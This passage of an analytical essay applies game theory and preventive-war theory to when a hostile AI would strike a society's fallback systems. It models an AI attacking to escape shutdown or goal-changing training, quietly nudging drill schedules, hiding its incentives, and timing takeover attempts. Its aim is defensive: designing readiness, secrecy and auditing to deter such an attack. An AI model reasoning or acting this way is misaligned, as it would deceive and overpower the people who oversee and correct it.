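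Officials also have to decide when to make the draw. If they draw a year's dates in January, the list can leak at any time during the year. If they roll a die every morning, there is no list to steal, but staff have no time to arrange cover for patients or children. More notice also means more people know. If 100 people have to prepare for a drill and each has a 1 percent chance of mentioning it where the AI can see, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will.

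### Sticking to the draw

A random schedule sometimes puts a drill in a very inconvenient week, and a manager will be tempted to postpone it. In the example, mean readiness falls from 0.67 to 0.50 if managers skip half of the random drills.

Skipping drills only when they are inconvenient harms the average less but makes the low point predictable. Suppose managers cancel every drill scheduled for October through December because everyone is busy. An attacker that can't see any drills but knows about this habit would expect 0.37 from a strike at the end of September and 0.44 from one at the end of December. It would therefore gain by waiting, even though the remaining drills take place on secret, random dates.

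Officials face the opposite temptation when the draw calls for low readiness. In the threshold example, a society gets the most protection by tossing a coin to choose between readiness levels of 0.8 and 0. If the toss gave 0, officials would have to leave the fallback unstaffed for the whole period and explain themselves if a storm knocked out the automated systems during that time. They would probably keep a few people on duty, which would cost money without reaching the threshold.

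An outside auditor could make the draw, keep a sealed record of it, and later check that the organisation followed it. The auditor shouldn't publish the record until it is too old to help an attacker. In the earlier examples, the wait was up to 11 periods, depending on how quickly readiness changes and how patient the attacker is.

An AI that helps with scheduling could also encourage people to cancel drills. It might truthfully point out that a drill on Thursday would clash with urgent maintenance, or it might schedule the maintenance to create the clash. Each postponement would look sensible by itself. This would be harder if the rules allowed only people to cancel a drill, without the AI's advice, and required the auditor to draw a new date within the month.

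## If waiting no longer pays, does the attacker strike at once or not at all?

An attacker with nothing to gain by waiting strikes at once if a strike has a positive expected payoff. If the payoff is negative now and always will be, the attacker never strikes. The no-wait condition can hold in both cases, because it only compares the expected payoff of striking at one time with that of striking at another.

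When a strike is worth making, removing the reason to wait can lead to more strikes. In the ten-period timetable, readiness falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and the attacker waits for the low point. Suppose 100 attackers face this timetable, their opportunities open evenly across the cycle, and δ reflects only the risk of losing the opportunity. About 22 lose their opportunity while waiting. If the society switches to secret draws averaging 0.65, all 100 strike immediately.

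| Out of 100 attackers | Timetable | Secret draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never strike | 22 | 0 |
| Strike and fail | 39 | 65 |
| Strike and succeed | 39 | 35 |

The secret draws prevent four successful strikes but add 26 failed ones, which may still kill people or wreck equipment. The draws leave the society worse off if a failed strike does more than about a sixth as much harm as a successful one.

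With the cost of failure of 0.6 used earlier, the secret draws deter all 100 attackers, while 78 still strike under the timetable.

### Better now than later

Political scientists study the pressure to strike early as a cause of preventive war, which Levy's *Preventive War* defines as using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power. Levy sums up its logic as "better now than later". A state with this motive wants a war soon, to avoid the risk of a worse one later. A state that preempts, by contrast, doesn't want a war but is responding to an attack that seems imminent.

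Levy's examples include shifts visible years ahead. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, partly because the trans-Siberian railway was about to strengthen Russia in East Asia. In 1914, German leaders feared the Russian army and railway reforms due to finish by 1917. Japan attacked even though, according to Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist explanations for war*, its chief of staff estimated only an even chance of winning, provided that the attack began immediately.

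Fearon asks why the two sides don't reach a settlement, since a war destroys things both want. One answer is that the side growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out when this leads to war.

For example, suppose two countries share an income every year. The winner of a war would take all of it from then on, but the war would permanently destroy 20 percent of it. The declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 40 percent chance from next year on. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the income every year. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole income this year and 0.52 every year after that, because the rising country could then expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war and would accept nothing less. With a discount factor of 0.95, peace is worth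 at most about 0.54 a year to the declining country, so it attacks.

If both sides are patient enough, war follows in this model whenever the rising country's chance of winning goes up by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of income that war destroys. Here that limit is 25 percentage points, and the rise is 30. Powell's condition compares what war would destroy with the shift in a single period, so a fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one of the same total size.

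Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to a possible war between people and AI, and considers commitment problems and information failures. AI would usually be the side gaining power. But when a society improves its fallback, a hostile AI's chances may decline.

In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera calls such a temporary advantage a window. Declining states may attack while it is open, or rush negotiations that could have avoided a war. Van Evera also argues that real windows are rare, though states often perceive them, and makes a similar claim about shifts of power in *Causes of War*. Perceptions of readiness matter because the attacker acts on what it expects. A government that boasted about a new training programme could provoke an early strike even if the programme later achieved little.

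Decline often doesn't lead to war. Levy points out that Britain didn't fight the United States as it lost its lead at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how often states that are tempted to attack do so. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that a statistical test needs a measure of what leaders expected, which observed power alone doesn't provide. Governments also have to consider voters and the postwar order, and these concerns might not restrain an AI.

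### Before a new regime starts

If a society announces a stronger fallback before it is ready, the attacker's best moment may be just before the start.

Suppose readiness is 0.60 today and falls by 0.03 each period, with B = 1, C = 0 and δ = 0.95. If nothing changes, the attacker does best by striking after six periods, when readiness is 0.42. Suppose the society instead decides to introduce secret random draws of readiness averaging 0.65. A strike would be worth 0.40 today but only 0.35 once the draws begin, so an attacker that knows about the plan will strike before they begin.

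| When the new regime starts | When the attacker strikes | Readiness at the strike | Overall chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never, or after at least 7 periods | After 6 periods | 0.42 | 43% |
| After 4 periods, announced today | After 3 periods | 0.51 | 42% |
| Next period, announced today | Now | 0.60 | 40% |
| Next period, and the attacker finds out when it starts | Next period | 0.65 on average | 33% |
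| Next period, and the attacker never finds out | After 6 periods | 0.65 on average | 26% |

The last column includes the chance that the attacker loses its opportunity before it strikes. With four periods' notice, the regime hardly protects the society against this attacker. Shorter notice helps slightly, and complete surprise helps much more. But a large training programme takes months, and an AI that helps run the organisation would probably notice it.

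Announcing the programme but choosing its start date at random wouldn't solve the problem. If the programme had more than about an 11 percent chance of starting in each period, the attacker would do better to strike immediately than to risk waiting too long. Even just stopping the decline would bring the strike forward, because at a steady 0.60 the attacker has no reason to wait and strikes now, with a 40 percent chance of success.

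The interval before the regime begins is safe only if a strike has a negative expected payoff throughout. With four periods' notice, readiness falls to 0.51 during that interval, so the cost of failure, C, would have to be at least 0.97 to deter a strike the whole time. A society that can raise the cost of failure quickly should therefore do so before announcing a slower improvement in readiness.

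Debs and Monteiro (2014) conclude in *Known Unknowns* that if a rival can see a country's investment in arms, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that this applies when the investment takes time to increase military power. If the investment might go undetected, the rival may attack on suspicion.

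The reassuring half probably doesn't apply to a hidden AI. A society that doesn't know it has an enemy can't be deterred by that enemy's threats, so it will go ahead with the investment. The risk of an attack on suspicion remains, because an AI that noticed unexplained hiring at a power company might strike before it knew what the new staff were for.

### Would an early strike be better?

If a hostile AI is going to strike anyway, the society might prefer it to strike early, while the AI is weaker and people depend on it less. The comparison is between

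chance of success now × harm now

and

chance that the opportunity lasts × chance of success later × harm later

For example, suppose a strike now would succeed 35 percent of the time and do 1 unit of harm, while a strike ten periods from now would succeed 60 percent of the time and do 2 units. With δ = 0.95, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of keeping its opportunity that long, so the expected harm is 0.72 if it waits and 0.35 if it strikes now. The society would prefer the early strike as long as the attacker's chance of keeping its opportunity for ten periods was above about 29 percent.

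A failed early strike might also warn the survivors. Suppose a second attacker would strike later, with an expected harm of 0.72, but people would stop it if the first attacker's strike failed. The first strike fails 65 percent of the time, so the warning prevents an expected harm of 0.47, which is more than the early strike is expected to cause. But this works only if people recognise the failed strike as an attack and act on it. They might easily mistake it for an ordinary software fault.

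When C = 0, the attacker and the society make nearly the same comparison. If the society's harm is proportional to the attacker's gain and both have the same beliefs, the attacker waits exactly when waiting increases expected harm. Making waiting less attractive can then only help the society, provided it doesn't make a strike now more likely to succeed. Any argument for letting the attacker wait must therefore identify a difference between the attacker's calculation and the society's.

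The attacker might overestimate how long its opportunity will last. Suppose the AI believes that δ is 0.95, but its developers are getting better at detecting misalignment and the true figure is 0.85. Just after a training round in the ten-period timetable, it waits for the low point, expecting a 60 percent chance of still being able to strike then. The real chance is 20 percent, so the plan succeeds only 10 percent of the time. If the society switched to secret draws, the AI would strike immediately and succeed 35 percent of the time, so the society would do much better to keep the timetable and leave the AI waiting.

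Delay also benefits society in ways the attacker may not take into account. People can use the AI's work while it waits, and what they learn about detecting misalignment may help them with later systems. The AI's goals might also change, or it might find a peaceful way to get what it wants, and then it would never strike.

### Can an AI afford to wait?

An AI still in training may have more reason to act soon than one already in service, because further training could change its goals. If a later version has different goals, that version's success may be worth little to the present one.

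Suppose an AI's chance of success is 10 percent now and rises by 5 percentage points with each round of training. Each round also changes its goals, which makes eventual success worth 10 percent less to the present AI. The AI does best to strike after seven rounds, when its chance of success is 45 percent. If each round reduces the value by 20 percent instead, the AI does best to strike after two rounds, with a 20 percent chance.

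So the first serious attempt might come from an AI that is only just capable of making one. Such an AI might still be worse than people at many tasks, and defences that would be useless against a stronger system could stop it.

The AI would no longer need to hurry if it learned to protect its goals from training before it became strong enough to strike. It might also put off the decision too long, because after several small changes to its goals, it would judge the next change by its new goals, and the remaining change would always look small.

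An AI might time its attack badly even if it were good at planning, as any system with even a 5 percent chance of taking over the world would arguably have to be. It might predict the world well but misjudge how much it should care about its own later versions. Some AIs might therefore strike too early and others wait too long, whatever the society did about readiness.

For timing to matter, an AI must also care about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period for a takeover to be useful. An AI that cares only about finishing today's work has no reason to pursue a plan that takes a year.

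Even an ambitious AI would compare a takeover with its best peaceful alternative. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. Striking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 percent, so readiness above 0.40 deters it. If its developers offered it an arrangement worth 80, readiness above 0.20 would be enough.

Reluctance to deceive or harm people has a similar effect. If the AI subtracts 10 from the value of any strike, whether or not it succeeds, the readiness needed to deter it falls from 0.40 to 0.30. But an AI that was certain of success would still strike, since striking would be worth 90 and not striking only 60. A modest reluctance matters most when a strike could well fail, and readiness helps to make failure more likely.

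### Trust and preemption

Saklakov also models people's choice between trusting the AI and trying to shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. Saklakov concludes that stable peace is possible if confrontation would leave the AI worse off, but not if the AI loses nothing by it, because people who understand its incentives will then move against it.

The condition for peace is easier to meet if a takeover can fail. In Saklakov's example with a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, freedom from that risk is worth 99 steps' reward to the AI, and cooperation is worth about 50. Suppose an attempt loses the AI one step's reward, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing further. The AI would then need about a 52 percent chance of success to gain from trying, so a readiness of 0.49 would deter it.

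Saklakov also keeps the risk of shutdown fixed, but a better fallback may raise it, because people who can manage without an AI can switch it off more readily. Suppose readiness rises from 0.50 to 0.65, but the risk of shutdown rises from 1 to 2 percent per step. Cooperation is then worth only about 34 steps' reward, and an AI that the weaker fallback would have deterred does slightly better by striking. If the risk rose to 10 percent, deterring the AI would take a readiness of about 0.90.

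The society could promise not to use its fallback to retire the AI sooner, but people might be tempted to break that promise once they could manage without the AI. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, except that here the people are the side gaining power.

The prediction of conflict also depends on what the AI would gain by resisting. Saklakov gives the AI a payoff of 0 if people shut it down while it cooperates, and describes its payoff from open conflict only as low. If that payoff were below 0, the AI would rather accept the shutdown than fight. But people would rather trust a cooperating AI than shut it down, and the AI would attack if they trusted it. No pair of fixed choices would then be stable, so each side would have to choose at random.

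Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. A misaligned AI would probably hide its incentives, so people might shut down a harmless system or trust a dangerous one.

Fearon compares such a standoff to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A stable peace is possible only if the advantage of moving first is smaller than the combined costs of fighting. If an AI would win 60 percent of the time by moving first and 40 percent if people moved first, those costs would have to exceed 20 percent of what was at stake. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914, when they seem to have had extreme views about the value of striking first.

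### Cautious and reckless attackers

A cautious attacker may choose not to strike even when the expected payoff is positive. Take the AI for which success is worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 60, and suppose it judges each outcome by the square root of its value. It then needs a 77 percent chance of success instead of 60 percent, so readiness above about 0.23 deters it.

If a strike can only succeed or fail, this kind of caution doesn't favour random readiness over a steady level, because the attacker's overall chance of success is the same under both. Random readiness has an advantage only if the attacker dislikes not knowing the odds, or if a strike can partly succeed.

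Suppose B and C are both 1, so a strike is worthwhile whenever readiness is below 0.50. Against a known, steady readiness of 0.45, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so it strikes. Now suppose readiness is either 0.65 or 0.25, with the same average, but the attacker can't learn how often each level occurs. If it plans for the worst, it assumes 0.65, expects a payoff of −0.30 and doesn't strike. Giving the worst case a weight of just over a quarter, and the average the rest, is also enough to deter it.

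The society would have to keep both the current readiness level and the odds of each level secret. If the attacker learned that the two levels were equally likely, it would again know that its chance of success was 55 percent. Hiding the odds would also make it harder for the public to check how well protected it was.

If a strike can partly succeed, a cautious attacker may dislike variation in readiness even when it knows the odds. Suppose its gain is the share of critical functions that the fallback can't carry, and it values that gain at its square root. A strike is then worth 0.77 to it if the fallback always carries 0.4 of those functions, but only 0.72 if the fallback is equally likely to carry 0.8 of them or none.

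A reckless attacker would do the opposite. If it planned for the best case in the example with unknown odds, it would assume a readiness of 0.25 and expect 0.50 from a strike. Levy cites evidence that people tend to take more risks when they face losses, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep their positions. Levy sees Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example. An AI that expects to be replaced might take similar risks, although it may not share this human tendency.

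Uncertainty can also give the attacker a reason to wait. Suppose it could learn whether readiness was 0.65 or 0.25 by watching for three periods, and the level would then last long enough for it to act. It would strike only if the level was 0.25. Waiting would have an expected payoff of at least 0.21 in today's terms, compared with 0.10 for striking immediately, so even an attacker that isn't cautious would do better to wait.
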